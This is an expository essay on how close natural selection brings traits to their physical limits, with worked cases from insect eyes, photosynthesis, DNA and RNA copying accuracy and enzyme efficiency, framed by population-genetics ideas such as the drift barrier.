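# When natural selection drives traits to physical performance limits

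## Physical limits, and how near a trait can be to one

Natural selection makes inherited variants more common when they help their carriers leave more offspring. Over long periods, it improves how well organisms see, move, digest and sense their surroundings. Physics limits each of these abilities. For example, no lens can focus light more sharply than diffraction allows, and no enzyme can process molecules faster than they reach it. Biologists and physicists have measured how close organisms come to such limits and found that it varies widely.

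Some traits come very close to their physical limits. Flies have a neuron called H1 that responds when the whole visual scene shifts. According to *Optimization principles, revisited* (Bialek, 2026), its performance is within a factor of two of the best that the signals from the fly's photoreceptors permit. The human eye can register single photons on a dark night. Other traits fall far short. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024) reports that the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds food by following chemical gradients, encodes about a hundredth of the information physically available to it. Crops typically store no more than one per cent of the sunlight that falls on them in a year. Explaining the difference requires concepts from population genetics to describe how selection works and from physics to define a limit.

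### Fitness, selection and drift

An organism's fitness is its expected reproductive success, which *Substitution load revisited* defines as the expected number of offspring that survive to adulthood. For most purposes, what matters is fitness relative to the rest of the population. The selection coefficient, s, is the difference in average fitness between carriers of two inherited variants, divided by the average fitness of the population. If the favoured variant makes up a fraction q of the gene copies in a population, q grows by about s × q × (1 − q) per generation, according to *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations*. With s = 0.01, a variant at 50 per cent gains a quarter of a percentage point per generation.

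Chance also changes these frequencies, because luck affects which individuals reproduce. Biologists call this genetic drift, and it is stronger in small populations. They express its strength through the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of drift. *GTDrift* gives the standard rule that a variant behaves as though it had no effect on fitness when the product of Ne and s is below one. Improvement therefore stalls short of perfection, at a level called the drift barrier, where the next gain would be too small for selection to overcome drift.

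The barrier varies among organisms with their effective population size (Ne). *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* (Lynch and Menor, 2025) reports that Ne generally falls between ten thousand and a billion. Among single-celled organisms, *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* lists about ten million for yeasts and about a hundred million or more for the ciliates *Paramecium* and *Tetrahymena*. If a mutation raises fitness by one part in a million (s), then Ne × s is 0.01 in a population with an Ne of ten thousand, and chance determines the mutation's fate. In a ciliate population with an Ne of a hundred million, the product is 100, and selection outweighs chance.

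A trait's performance is a physical quantity that experimenters can measure in the lab, such as photons detected or reactions per second, whereas fitness depends on how many descendants an organism leaves. The fitness elasticity links the two. It is the percentage change in fitness that follows from a one per cent change in performance. If the elasticity is 0.001, a mutation that improves performance by one per cent has a selection coefficient of only 0.00001.

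The elasticity is usually unknown, and even its sign can be in doubt, because better performance also has drawbacks. Bialek gives the example of night vision. The benefit of a more sensitive eye seems obvious, but the receptor cells that provide it are among the body's heaviest users of energy, and nobody knows how to weigh that energy use against the benefit. In plants, fitness and performance clearly differ. Blankenship, Tiede and Barber (2011), in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, point out that selection in the wild favors reproductive success, not the mass of plant matter per field that an agronomist or an energy engineer would measure.

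### What a limit consists of

Bialek argues that anyone who calls a trait the best possible owes an account of what "best" means and of what counts as possible. Spelled out, a physical limit has three ingredients: a task, a measure of success at the task, and a list of constraints that any solution must respect. The limit is the highest value of the measure that the constraints allow. The distance to the limit is then the ratio of the best possible performance to the observed performance, so that a trait at its limit has a distance of one and a trait that achieves a tenth of what it could has a distance of ten. (Where a smaller number is better, as with blur, the ratio is the other way up.)

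Most disagreements about whether a trait is "optimal" are about which constraints to include. The shortest list contains only physical limits that apply to any device, living or manufactured, such as diffraction and the random arrival of photons. Using only these limits, Bialek roughly estimates that an ideal photon counter watching the same scene as the fly's H1 neuron, through about a thousand of the eye's lenses, could just detect a shift of 0.04 degrees. The actual neuron distinguishes steps that differ by 0.12 degrees about three times out of four. A longer list adds the limits of the organism's own components. Real photoreceptors are noisier than ideal photon counters when the signal changes quickly, and the factor of two quoted for H1 comes from a fuller calculation that takes their measured noise as given.

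A third kind of list includes a limit on total resources. Heras and Laughlin, in *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design*, asked how an insect should divide a fixed investment between lenses, which sharpen the image, and photoreceptors, which reduce its noise. They measured investment as eye volume per unit of visual field and added an equivalent volume for the energy that photoreceptors use. For a given total, one division captures the most information. Insects that fly by day give 40 to 80 per cent of the eye's volume to photoreceptors, in line with the model's optimum. The energy term is poorly known, so Heras and Laughlin used a range of values, and their result supports the general pattern better than it supports any exact ratio.

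Each constraint added when calculating a trait's performance limit either lowers the limit, bringing it closer to the trait's actual performance, or leaves it unchanged. If every detail of an organism's actual construction counts as a constraint, then every trait is at its limit and the idea is empty. A claim that a trait is near its limit is therefore more interesting when it assumes fewer constraints.

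Researchers can also choose the wrong task. The evolutionary biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected that many features of organisms are by-products of how bodies are built and serve no function of their own. Bialek treats this objection as a caution and responds that the task must be hard enough that an arbitrary design would fail at it. For example, he and his collaborators calculated how much information light receptors capture when arranged in a perfect lattice and when scattered at random. Over a wide range of conditions, the random array does only a few per cent worse. An eye within a few per cent of that optimum would therefore give no evidence that selection had worked on the arrangement.

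### The insect eye

The lens of the insect eye is the classic case of a trait that theory predicts from a physical limit. A compound eye is a dome covered with many small lenses, each of which directs light from one direction onto receptors and so contributes roughly one pixel. The task is to resolve fine detail, the measure is the angle over which the eye blurs the scene (smaller is better), and the constraints are the radius R of the dome and the wavelength λ of light.

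Narrowing the lenses of an insect's eye reduces one source of blur but increases another. Neighbouring lenses of width d on a dome of radius R point in directions that differ by about d/R radians, and the eye cannot separate details much finer than that, so narrower lenses would help. But light spreads as it passes through a small opening, and this diffraction blurs each pixel over an angle of about λ/d, where λ is the wavelength, so the blur grows as the lens shrinks. For green light and a lens 30 micrometres wide, the spread is about one degree. The pupil of a human eye is about eighty times wider, so diffraction blurs human vision much less than insect vision.

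The best compromise lies where the two blurs are equal:

d/R = λ/d, and therefore d = √(λR).

A slightly more careful calculation combines the two blurs as if they were independent errors, so the square of the total blur is (d/R)² + (λ/d)². Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives d⁴ = λ²R², so d is again √(λR), and the smallest total blur is √(2λ/R).

The physicist Richard Feynman applied this formula to the bee's eye in his introductory lectures of the early 1960s. According to *Section 36–4 The compound (insect) eye* (2024), a commentary on the lecture, he used a wavelength of 400 nanometres and guessed that the eye has a radius of 3 millimetres, which gives a lens 35 micrometres wide. The book he consulted gave the actual width as 30 micrometres.

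The famous agreement between prediction and measurement came partly from a lucky guess. The commentary cites a later measurement of the honeybee's eye that found a radius of 1.22 millimetres and lenses 32 micrometres wide. With that radius and Feynman's wavelength, the formula gives 22 micrometres, so the real lens is about 45 per cent wider than predicted. A longer wavelength and a standard correction factor for diffraction raise the prediction to 27 micrometres.

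The bee's eye still performs close to its limit, because a lens of somewhat the wrong width adds little blur. By the formula for total blur, a lens 45 per cent too wide makes the image only 13 per cent blurrier than the ideal lens would, and one twice the ideal width makes it less than 50 per cent blurrier. Near an optimum like this, large differences in design produce small differences in performance, and presumably still smaller differences in fitness.

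One species is a weak test, and the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow had already made a better one in 1952. As Bialek tells it, Barlow went through the drawers of the natural history museum in Cambridge, measured insects with heads of many sizes, and found that lens width grows as the square root of head radius. An insect with a head four times as large has lenses about twice as wide. The conflict between geometry and diffraction predicts this square root without adjusting any parameter. The match is unlikely to be an accident, because other simple rules would give different results. Lens width would grow in proportion to the head if every insect had the same number of lenses, and would not grow at all if development fixed the size of a lens.

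A stricter standard is the lens spacing needed to catch the finest stripes that diffraction lets through. Each stripe, light or dark, needs its own lens, so the lens width multiplied by the angle between neighbouring lenses must equal half a wavelength, or 0.25 micrometres for green light. Horridge, in *The separation of visual axes in apposition compound eyes*, measured this product in a number of large-eyed insects and crustaceans. The closest to the limit was a sand wasp that hunts in bright sunshine, at about 0.3 micrometres.

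The prediction fails where something other than resolution matters more. In dim light, an eye receives few photons, and brightness measured from N photons is uncertain by a fraction of about 1/√N. A lens twice as wide gathers four times the light, so wide lenses and coarse pixels work better. Fast flight also makes fine resolution less useful. If a receptor takes ten milliseconds to respond while the insect turns at 200 degrees per second, the image smears over two degrees, and the extra detail from lenses that resolve one degree is lost. Bialek says that large, slow insects flying at noon should reach the diffraction limit, that others should not, and that this is broadly correct. A moth's eye might be excellent for seeing at dusk, even though it would seem poorly designed if judged by its daytime acuity.

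### Photosynthesis, and where to draw the boundary

Photosynthesis is almost perfectly efficient in its first stage and very wasteful later. In the first stage, pigment molecules absorb a photon and pass its energy to a reaction centre, where it separates an electron from its molecule. The quantum efficiency, which is the share of absorbed photons that cause this separation, reaches 98 to 99 per cent in weak light, according to *A Quantum trajectory picture of single photon absorption and energy transport* (2021). Researchers usually infer this number from changes in fluorescence rather than by following individual photons, but it is consistent with the nearly 100 per cent that Blankenship and colleagues give for favourable conditions.

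Green sulfur bacteria, however, deliver only about 30 per cent of the absorbed energy to the reaction centre, which *Shedding Light on Primary Donors in Photosynthetic Reaction Centers* describes as unusually low. This figure also excludes photons that the pigments fail to absorb. *Single-photon absorption by single photosynthetic light-harvesting complexes* (2018) distinguishes efficiency per absorbed photon from efficiency per arriving photon, which can be much lower and is often the fairer basis for comparing whole systems.

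More energy is lost outside that first step. Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, traced the losses from sunlight to plant matter for a leaf at 30 °C in air with 387 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Plants cannot use the wavelengths that carry 51.3 per cent of the sun's energy, and leaves reflect or transmit another 4.9 per cent. A further 6.6 per cent is lost because a blue photon carries more energy than a red one and chlorophyll sheds the surplus as heat. Thermodynamics then limits how much of the remainder the reaction centres can turn into chemical work, which leaves 26 per cent of the original energy.

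From here the two main types of plant differ. In C3 plants, which include wheat, rice and soybean, 12.6 per cent remains after carbohydrate synthesis. Photorespiration, a wasteful side reaction in which the carbon-fixing enzyme Rubisco picks up oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, cuts this to 6.5 per cent, and the plant's own respiration cuts it to 4.6. C4 plants such as maize use energy to concentrate carbon dioxide around Rubisco, so only 8.5 per cent remains after carbohydrate synthesis. But they avoid photorespiration and finish with 6.0 per cent.

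These final figures are limits for plants with C3 or C4 photosynthesis, including Rubisco and its flaw. Blankenship and colleagues calculate a looser limit of about 12 per cent, assuming only the absorption band of chlorophyll and two light-driven stages in series. The second law of thermodynamics would allow about 66 per cent for solar cells that combine several light-absorbing materials. Measured efficiency also depends on the period covered. C3 and C4 crops reach 3.5 and 4.3 per cent during rapid growth, but a full year includes months in which a field grows little or nothing. The table compares some combinations of limit and measurement.

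| Input and output | Constraints assumed | Best possible | Observed | Distance to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed photons to separated charges, weak light | One charge per photon | 100% | 98–99% | 1.01–1.02 |
| Sunlight to biomass, rapid growth, C3 | The C3 pathway as it exists | 4.6% | 3.5% | 1.3 |
| Sunlight to biomass, rapid growth, C4 | The C4 pathway as it exists | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.4 |
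| Sunlight to harvested biomass, whole year | Chlorophyll and two light-driven stages | about 12% | 1% or less | 12 or more |

The plants are the same from the second row to the last. Someone could cite the first row to present photosynthesis as a triumph of evolution, or the last to show how much room evolution leaves for engineers. The only way to prevent this selective use is to fix the task and the constraints before looking at the number, and to keep them the same when comparing traits.

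### Four conditions

One hypothesis for why some traits are much closer to their physical limits than others is that selection tends to drive a trait close to its limit when four conditions hold.

1. Improvements in performance strongly and directly affect reproduction, so that even small gains near the limit have selection coefficients large enough to overcome drift.
2. The trait serves one well-defined task, so that an improvement at it does not come at the expense of another.
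3. Noise sets the limit, and materials do not. A noise-limited trait runs up against random fluctuation in the signal itself, such as the irregular arrival of photons. A materials-limited trait runs up against the strength, speed, conductivity or chemistry of what the organism is built from, and physics may permit far better materials than cells can make.
4. Small inherited steps lead to the limit, with no long stretch along the way in which the intermediate forms are worse than what came before.

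The two worked cases give the conditions some early support. An insect lens can widen or narrow by small degrees, and sharp sight plausibly affects survival in a day-flying hunter. However, diffraction is neither a random fluctuation nor a defect of materials, so the lens meets the third condition only loosely. Photosynthesis seems to violate the fourth. Its two light-driven stages compete for the same part of the spectrum, which cuts energy efficiency nearly in half compared with a design that split the spectrum between them. Blankenship and colleagues suspect that the low overall efficiency is partly inherited from older organisms whose chemistry served other purposes.

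Two cases chosen for their clarity are not enough to test the four conditions. Once a trait is known to be near its limit, anyone can think of reasons why selection on it must have been strong. The conditions are therefore testable only if evidence other than the trait's distance from its limit shows whether they hold. Tests also need to include traits that could contradict the conditions, especially traits that meet all four and still fall far short of the limit. Near-optimal traits make better papers than mediocre ones, so the published examples probably overstate how common near-perfection is.

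The same question arises about general learning ability, the capacity to improve from experience at many tasks, including new ones. Estimates of how far artificial intelligence could surpass the human brain depend partly on how much room for improvement evolution left, and researchers dispute how efficient the brain is. Nobody has a formula like √(λR) for the best possible learner, so the conditions under which other traits came near their limits are among the few kinds of indirect evidence.

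## How much a further improvement must matter to survival and reproduction

The first of the four conditions is that improvements in performance affect reproduction strongly and directly. One formula covers both requirements. When a mutation raises performance by a small proportion, its selection coefficient is roughly

s ≈ fitness elasticity × proportional improvement.

*Enzyme kinetics shapes the growth response of metabolic networks* applies the same idea to enzymes. It expresses selection on each property of an enzyme as the proportional change in a cell's growth rate for a given proportional change in that property. The formula covers selection on the trait itself, but a trait can also change because selection acts on another trait that shares its genes.

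Strength is the size of the elasticity. Directness matters because the elasticity of an indirect effect is the product of the elasticities of its links. Suppose a 1 per cent faster enzyme lets a cell process 0.5 per cent more sugar, each extra 1 per cent of sugar speeds growth by 0.2 per cent, and each extra 1 per cent of growth adds 0.5 per cent to the number of descendants. The overall elasticity is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05. Rare use weakens selection further. If a faster enzyme helps only in the one generation in a hundred that encounters a particular food, its average selection coefficient is a hundredth of what it would be if every generation encountered that food.

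### When selection outweighs chance

A new mutation starts as a single copy. Most new mutations soon disappear, including most beneficial ones, because their first carriers happen not to pass them on. A few spread until they replace every other version of the gene, which biologists call fixation. The probability of fixation shows how large s must be for selection to make a difference.

In a diploid species, in which each individual carries two copies of every gene, a population of N individuals has 2N copies. If a mutation has no effect on fitness, every copy has the same chance of being the ancestor of all future copies, so the new mutation reaches fixation with probability 1/(2N). For a beneficial mutation, the textbook chapter *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022) gives a probability of about twice the advantage per copy, multiplied by Ne/N. Let s be the advantage of an individual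 with two copies over an individual with none, so that each copy contributes s/2. The probability is then s × Ne/N, and it exceeds the probability for a mutation without effect when

s × Ne/N > 1/(2N), and therefore s > 1/(2Ne).

The actual number of individuals cancels out, so the threshold depends only on the effective population size and equals 1/(2Ne). It is 0.00005 for an Ne of ten thousand and 0.000000005 for an Ne of a hundred million. Defining s as the advantage per copy would halve the threshold to 1/(4Ne), and using the rule of thumb that Ne × s must exceed one would double it to 1/Ne. These differences hardly matter, because the transition is gradual.

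The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived the full formula in 1962. If S is 2 × Ne × s, a beneficial mutation is S/(1 − e^(−S)) times as likely to reach fixation as a mutation that has no effect. At the threshold, where S is 1, this factor is 1.6, and for a harmful mutation of the same size it is 0.6. When S is 0.1, the two factors are 1.05 and 0.95, so whether either mutation reaches fixation depends almost entirely on chance. When S is 10, the beneficial mutation is ten times as likely to reach fixation as one without effect, and the harmful mutation is less than 1/2,000 as likely.

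Populations can stop improving well before S falls to 1, because mutations that worsen performance usually outnumber those that improve it. Experimenters have seen this bias in lines propagated from only one or two individuals per generation, which leaves selection almost powerless. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* reports that the fitness of such lines declines slowly but consistently. By Kimura's formula, a mutation that improves performance is e^S times as likely to reach fixation as one that worsens it by the same amount. If the harmful mutations arise a hundred times as often, the two kinds balance where e^S = 100, or S is about 4.6.

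Lynch (2018), in *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, derived a more general version of this balance. Over long periods, the probability of finding a population at a given average level of a trait is proportional to the probability of that level under mutation and drift alone, multiplied by the population's mean fitness raised to the power 2Ne. With an Ne of 10,000, the power is 20,000, so a fitness difference of one part in a thousand changes the fitness term by a factor of about 500 million, but a difference of one part in a million changes it by a factor of only 1.02.

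Linkage between neighbouring genes makes the threshold even less sharp, because a beneficial mutation can be lost along with a harmful one on the same stretch of chromosome. Devi, Speyer and Lynch (2022), in *The Divergence of Mean Phenotypes Under Persistent Directional Selection*, simulated this interference. For a site inherited independently of its neighbours, selection takes over from drift across roughly a tenfold range of population size. When many sites were inherited as one block, the same transition spanned several orders of magnitude. In large blocks, the interference makes Ne inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of linked sites, so having a thousand times as many sites reduces Ne about tenfold.

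### An enzyme with diminishing returns

For many traits, the elasticity shrinks as performance rises. Hartl, Dykhuizen and Dean (1985) argued that this happens to many metabolic enzymes, and that prolonged selection therefore brings them to a point where further small improvements barely affect fitness.

A cell processes its food through a series of enzymes, each of which resists the flow in inverse proportion to its activity. Let x be the activity of one enzyme, scaled so that at x = 1 its resistance equals that of all the others combined. If that combined resistance is set to 1, the total resistance is 1 + 1/x, and the flow is proportional to 1/(1 + 1/x) = x/(1 + x). Doubling the activity of a very slow enzyme nearly doubles the flow, whereas doubling that of a very fast one hardly changes it, because the other enzymes account for almost all the resistance.

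Suppose that fitness is proportional to the flow. The elasticity is then 1/(1 + x), so a 1 per cent improvement in the enzyme has

s ≈ 0.01/(1 + x).

Selection loses its hold when this value falls to 1/(2Ne), which happens at 1 + x = 0.02 × Ne.

| Effective population size (Ne) | Threshold for s | Activity (x) at which 1% improvements stall | Fitness still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | about 200 | 0.5% |
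| 1 million | 0.0000005 | about 20,000 | 0.005% |
| 100 million | 0.000000005 | about 2 million | 0.00005% |

Fitness can be a misleading guide to physical performance, as the last two columns show. If the laws of physics allowed an activity of one million, the enzyme in the smallest population would stop improving at 1/5,000 of that limit, yet the organism would still have 99.5 per cent of the greatest possible fitness. In the largest population, the enzyme could reach its physical limit before it met the drift barrier.

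These numbers depend on the assumed step of 1 per cent, which is reasonable for proteins. According to *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*, surveys generally imply that most single amino acid changes alter a protein's performance by less than 1 per cent. Selection can improve a trait further if larger steps are available. In a population with an Ne of ten thousand, mutations that double the activity remain effective until x is about 10,000. Selection achieves less when harmful mutations outnumber beneficial ones. If they are a hundred times as common, improvement by 1 per cent steps stalls near x = 42 in the same population.

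Dean, Dykhuizen and Hartl (1986) measured such a curve in *Fitness as a function of β-galactosidase activity in Escherichia coli*. *E. coli* uses the enzyme β-galactosidase to split the sugar lactose. They grew pairs of strains with different versions of the enzyme in chemostats, culture vessels with a steady inflow of fresh medium. Lactose was the limiting food, and the strain that used it faster became more common. A strain with about 5 per cent of the normal enzyme activity grew 95 per cent as fast as the normal strain. Even with about 1 per cent of the activity, growth was 80 per cent of normal.

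Dean and colleagues calculated from the fitted curve that a 1 per cent increase in activity above normal would raise fitness by 0.000036. This gives an elasticity of 0.0036 and an x of about 280 for the normal enzyme. These figures apply to strains that make the enzyme all the time. The estimated gain is about four times as large for strains that, like wild *E. coli*, switch it on only when lactose is present.

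The curve is more certain for badly damaged enzymes than for nearly normal ones. One strain with 25 per cent less activity grew 1.1 per cent more slowly than normal, and another with 36 per cent more activity grew 0.6 per cent faster. Both growth differences are several times larger than the curve predicts. Neither strain's measured activity differed significantly from normal, so the results do not establish the elasticity near the normal level, but they suggest that it could be higher than 0.0036.

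β-galactosidase also seems to have stopped improving too early for drift to be the whole explanation. Bacteria carry one copy of each gene, and the same reasoning gives them the same threshold of 1/(2Ne). Dean and colleagues suggest that selection in nature might be 10 or even 100 times weaker than in their chemostats, because *E. coli* has many other foods. A 1 per cent improvement would then have an s of at least 0.00000036. With an Ne of a hundred million, this is still about 70 times the threshold. Something else must hold the enzyme back, such as a cost of greater activity or a shortage of suitable mutations, unless the effective population size is far smaller than the usual estimates.

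The permease that brings lactose into the cell is harder to reconcile with the first condition. In *Metabolic flux and fitness*, Dykhuizen, Dean and Hartl (1987) estimated that a 1 per cent change in the permease's activity changes the flow of lactose through the pathway by 0.55 per cent. In a lactose-limited culture, selection on the permease should therefore be about 150 times as strong as selection on β-galactosidase. Yet the permease is less efficient than they expected, and they considered whether selection favours an intermediate level of activity. A high elasticity for one measure of performance evidently does not guarantee that selection will raise that measure to its maximum.

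Saturating curves are common among other proteins. Isopropylmalate dehydrogenase, an *E. coli* enzyme for making the amino acid leucine, lies far along the plateau of such a curve. *Pervasive Cryptic Epistasis in Molecular Evolution* predicts selection coefficients below 0.00001 per generation for 65 per cent of a set of mutations in this enzyme. According to *Recent insights into the genotype–phenotype relationship from massively parallel genetic assays*, yeast Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, is also on a plateau. As an exception, the same review describes three natural versions of another enzyme that had room to improve fitness under the conditions of the experiment, which may have differed from those in which they evolved.

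### Mutation rates across species

The saturating enzyme example implies that species with larger effective populations should perform better at the same task. Michael Lynch proposed the drift-barrier hypothesis to explain why the accuracy of DNA copying differs among species in this way. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection generally favours more accurate copying. As the error rate falls, each further improvement prevents fewer harmful mutations, and eventually the benefit is too small for selection to overcome drift.

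The benefit of accurate DNA copying is indirect in sexual species. If a gene variant makes copying less accurate, the extra mutations it causes mostly lie on other chromosomes and separate from the variant within a few generations. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* reports Lynch's estimate that selection against such a variant therefore roughly equals the fitness cost of the mutations it causes in a single generation. As a hypothetical example, if a more accurate variant prevents one harmful mutation per hundred offspring, and each such mutation lowers fitness by 0.1 per cent, the variant's advantage is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. Drift would overwhelm this advantage in a population with an effective size (Ne) of ten thousand but not in one with an Ne of a million.

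Mutation rates per nucleotide, the unit of DNA, vary about a thousandfold across species. Lynch and Menor describe them as falling with the 0.76 power of the effective population size (Ne). The figures that Devi and colleagues used imply about one mutation per hundred million nucleotides per generation at an Ne of ten thousand, and extending the relationship to an Ne of a hundred million gives about one per hundred billion. In *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016) used direct measurements from 14 species to infer that the rate of mutations that insert or delete short pieces of DNA also falls as Ne rises.

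These comparisons indicate that most species are far from the physical limit. Li, Baehr and colleagues (2025), in *A narrow range of transcript-error rates across the Tree of Life*, reason that a limit set by the physics of molecules should be about the same in every cell. If the most accurate species can copy DNA with a thousand times fewer errors than the least accurate, the least accurate species has an error rate at least a thousand times the limit, unless accuracy is much more burdensome for some organisms than for others. In a laboratory experiment, researchers disabled one of the main systems that repair copying errors in some asexual populations, and lower mutation rates then evolved by other routes. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* describes this as a sign of substantial excess capacity in the remaining systems.

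The correlation with population size is weaker evidence than it looks, because biologists do not measure Ne independently of the mutation rate. They usually estimate it from the genetic diversity at sites with little effect on fitness, which in a diploid population is about 4 × Ne × the mutation rate, by dividing that diversity by four times the mutation rate. Lynch gives a range for this diversity of 0.001 to 0.1, only a hundredfold. If mutation rates differed a thousandfold for some unrelated reason, the division alone would tend to give species with low rates large estimates of Ne. However, microbes do have far larger populations than vertebrates, and this contrast does not depend on the calculation.

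The drift-barrier hypothesis has less support within narrower groups. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* describes a difference of two to three orders of magnitude between the mutation rates of single-celled eukaryotes and vertebrates, but it is less clear whether drift explains the variation among mammals or even among all vertebrates. *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* describes the energy and many genes that organisms need to repair DNA. Because of these demands, selection might stop favouring greater accuracy before drift prevents further improvement. The broad pattern fits the hypothesis well, but it does not rule out a contribution from the demands of DNA repair.

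### Errors that no descendant inherits

Cells also transcribe genes, copying them into RNA that serves as instructions for making proteins. Transcription errors provide a harder test of the drift-barrier hypothesis. They can waste energy and produce faulty proteins, so selection should reduce them most effectively in species with large populations.

Traverse and Ochman (2016) found a different pattern. Their corrected rate for *E. coli* was 8.2 errors per 100,000 nucleotides, according to an entry in BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements (*Transcription error rate over all conditions (corrected value)*). They expected more errors in *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, because it has a small effective population and is missing repair systems. Its corrected rate was lower, at 4.7 per 100,000 (BioNumbers, *Transcription error rate (corrected values)*). Yeast also has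 a smaller effective population than *E. coli*, but other work found a rate of only about 0.4 per 100,000. Selection should have been most effective in *E. coli*, yet its error rate was the highest of the three, about twenty times that of yeast.

Meer, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *High Transcriptional Error Rates Vary as a Function of Gene Expression Level*, accepted the high rate and explained it through a version of the drift barrier. A species can reduce the harm from transcription errors by making the whole copying apparatus more accurate or by making each gene's product more tolerant of errors. Tolerance has to evolve gene by gene, and each step brings a benefit so small that selection can favor it only in a very large population. Once *E. coli* has evolved this tolerance, it has less need for accurate transcription. Meer and colleagues predicted that selection would also have lowered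 the error rate in the genes that *E. coli* uses most, and they found such a trend.

Li and Lynch (2020) questioned the earlier measurements in *Universally high transcript error rates in bacteria*. Using a gentler method of cutting RNA, they found only 0.58 errors per 100,000 nucleotides in *E. coli*. They attribute part of the difference to chemical damage during the earlier sample preparation, which can convert the RNA letter C into U. This damage cannot easily explain the whole difference, because Meer and colleagues had excluded C-to-U changes and still calculated a rate of 4.1 per 100,000 from the older data.

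Li and colleagues later surveyed 21 species with the gentler method. They also found that the most heavily used genes in *E. coli* had slightly more errors, the opposite of the earlier trend. The new data remove the twentyfold anomaly but still do not fit the simple prediction. Error rates for the RNA copies of protein-coding genes differed only about fivefold among species, with no clear difference between bacteria and animals. Li and colleagues built a drift-barrier model that took account of population size and the number of errors per cell. The simplest form of the model predicts that the error rate falls in inverse proportion to a combined measure that varied about 100,000-fold among the species. In the fitted relationship, the error rate fell by only about half over that range, and the relationship explained only about 20 per cent of the variation.

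Comparing the accuracy of RNA and DNA synthesis supports the first condition better than comparing species does. The enzymes that make DNA and RNA handle similar molecules, and both can correct some of their mistakes. Yet Li and colleagues report that transcription errors are more than 10,000 times as frequent as mutations in nearly all the single-celled species they examined, and about 1,000 times as frequent in multicellular ones. Speed does not explain the difference, since bacteria make RNA more slowly than DNA.

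Errors in copying DNA affect reproduction much more than errors in transcribing it into RNA. A mutation can pass to every descendant of the cell, whereas a faulty RNA molecule usually breaks down before the cell divides. Cells also make one mistake per 100 to 1,000 amino acids when they build proteins from RNA, so most faulty proteins would exist even if transcription were perfect. More accurate transcription therefore increases fitness much less than more accurate DNA copying does, and cells transcribe DNA much less accurately than they copy it. This does not explain why the transcription error rate is so similar from bacteria to humans.

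Splicing, another step in RNA processing, fits the hypothesis better. In splicing, animal cells cut unwanted pieces out of RNA copies and join the rest together. *Random genetic drift sets an upper limit on mRNA splicing accuracy* concludes that drift limits how far selection can reduce splicing errors. It also notes that total error rates need not fall steadily as populations grow, for the reason Meer and colleagues gave.

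### The average enzyme

Enzymes allow a broader test, because biochemists have measured thousands of them against the same physical limits. An enzyme's turnover number, kcat, is the number of molecules that one enzyme molecule converts per second when its raw material, or substrate, is plentiful. The ratio kcat/KM measures performance when substrate is scarce, where KM is the substrate concentration at which the enzyme works at half its maximum speed. Diffusion of substrate to the enzyme usually caps kcat/KM at between 10⁸ and 10⁹ per molar per second.

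Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011), in *The moderately efficient enzyme*, collected published values for several thousand enzymes. The median turnover number (kcat) was about 10 per second and the median kcat/KM about 10⁵ per molar per second, according to BioNumbers' *Median kcat/KM number for the entire data set of enzymes*, which quotes the survey. A typical enzyme's kcat/KM is therefore 1,000 to 10,000 times below the diffusion limit. The gap for kcat is larger, since the theoretical maximum used in the survey is 10⁶ to 10⁷ per second.

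The difference between enzyme rates measured in the laboratory and those in cells appears far too small to explain such gaps. *Global characterization of in vivo enzyme catalytic rates* reports that the two typically differ by about 3.5-fold in *E. coli*.

Bar-Even and colleagues suspected that weak selection was part of the explanation, and compared enzymes with different roles. Central metabolism extracts energy and building materials from food, and nearly every cell depends on it continuously. Secondary metabolism makes more specialised substances, such as pigments and toxins, which tend to matter only at certain times. According to BioNumbers, enzymes in the central pathways for carbohydrates and energy had a median kcat of 79 per second, against 2.5 in secondary metabolism. The central enzymes' kcat/KM was about six times as high. Yeast shows a similar pattern. *Improving the phenotype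 predictions of a yeast genome‐scale metabolic model* reports a median kcat of 120 per second for carbohydrate and energy metabolism, against 71 for all the enzymes in the model.

This thirtyfold difference is in the direction expected from the first condition, but it is small compared with the remaining gap. A central enzyme that converts 79 molecules per second is still more than 10,000 times slower than the theoretical maximum. The two groups also carry out different reactions, so chemistry may explain some of the difference. Bar-Even and colleagues found that the substrate affects performance, since enzymes seem to have more trouble binding small molecules tightly. Many reactions may never be able to approach 10⁶ per second at the temperatures and pressures of life.

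Population size seems to affect enzyme performance less than the simplest theory predicts. In the saturating example, an enzyme stops improving at an activity proportional to Ne, so bacterial enzymes should outperform animal enzymes by several orders of magnitude. However, *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that the survey found only slightly better performance in prokaryotes, the group of simple cells that includes bacteria, than in organisms with more complex cells. Either other constraints stop bacterial enzymes from improving first, or selection on them differs from the simple curve.

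Triosephosphate isomerase, the famous exception, works almost at the diffusion limit. It converts one small sugar phosphate into another during the breakdown of glucose. Albery and Knowles (1976), in *Evolution of enzyme function and the development of catalytic efficiency*, analysed the individual steps of this reaction and concluded that the enzyme had little left to gain from faster chemistry, because the arrival and departure of molecules now limited its rate.

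The enzyme's position in central metabolism makes strong selection plausible. But because the curve saturates, an enzyme this fast should long ago have stopped limiting the flow of sugar, and further improvements should then have brought almost no benefit through faster flow. Selection could still have favoured a faster enzyme because it saves protein. A cell whose enzyme is 1 per cent faster can make 1 per cent less of it and keep the flow unchanged. If growth falls roughly in proportion to the share of its protein that a cell devotes to the enzyme, s is about 0.01 times that share. For an enzyme that makes up 1 per cent of the protein, s is 0.0001, far above the threshold in any large microbial population. For one that makes up a millionth, s is 0.00000001, close to the threshold when Ne is a hundred million.

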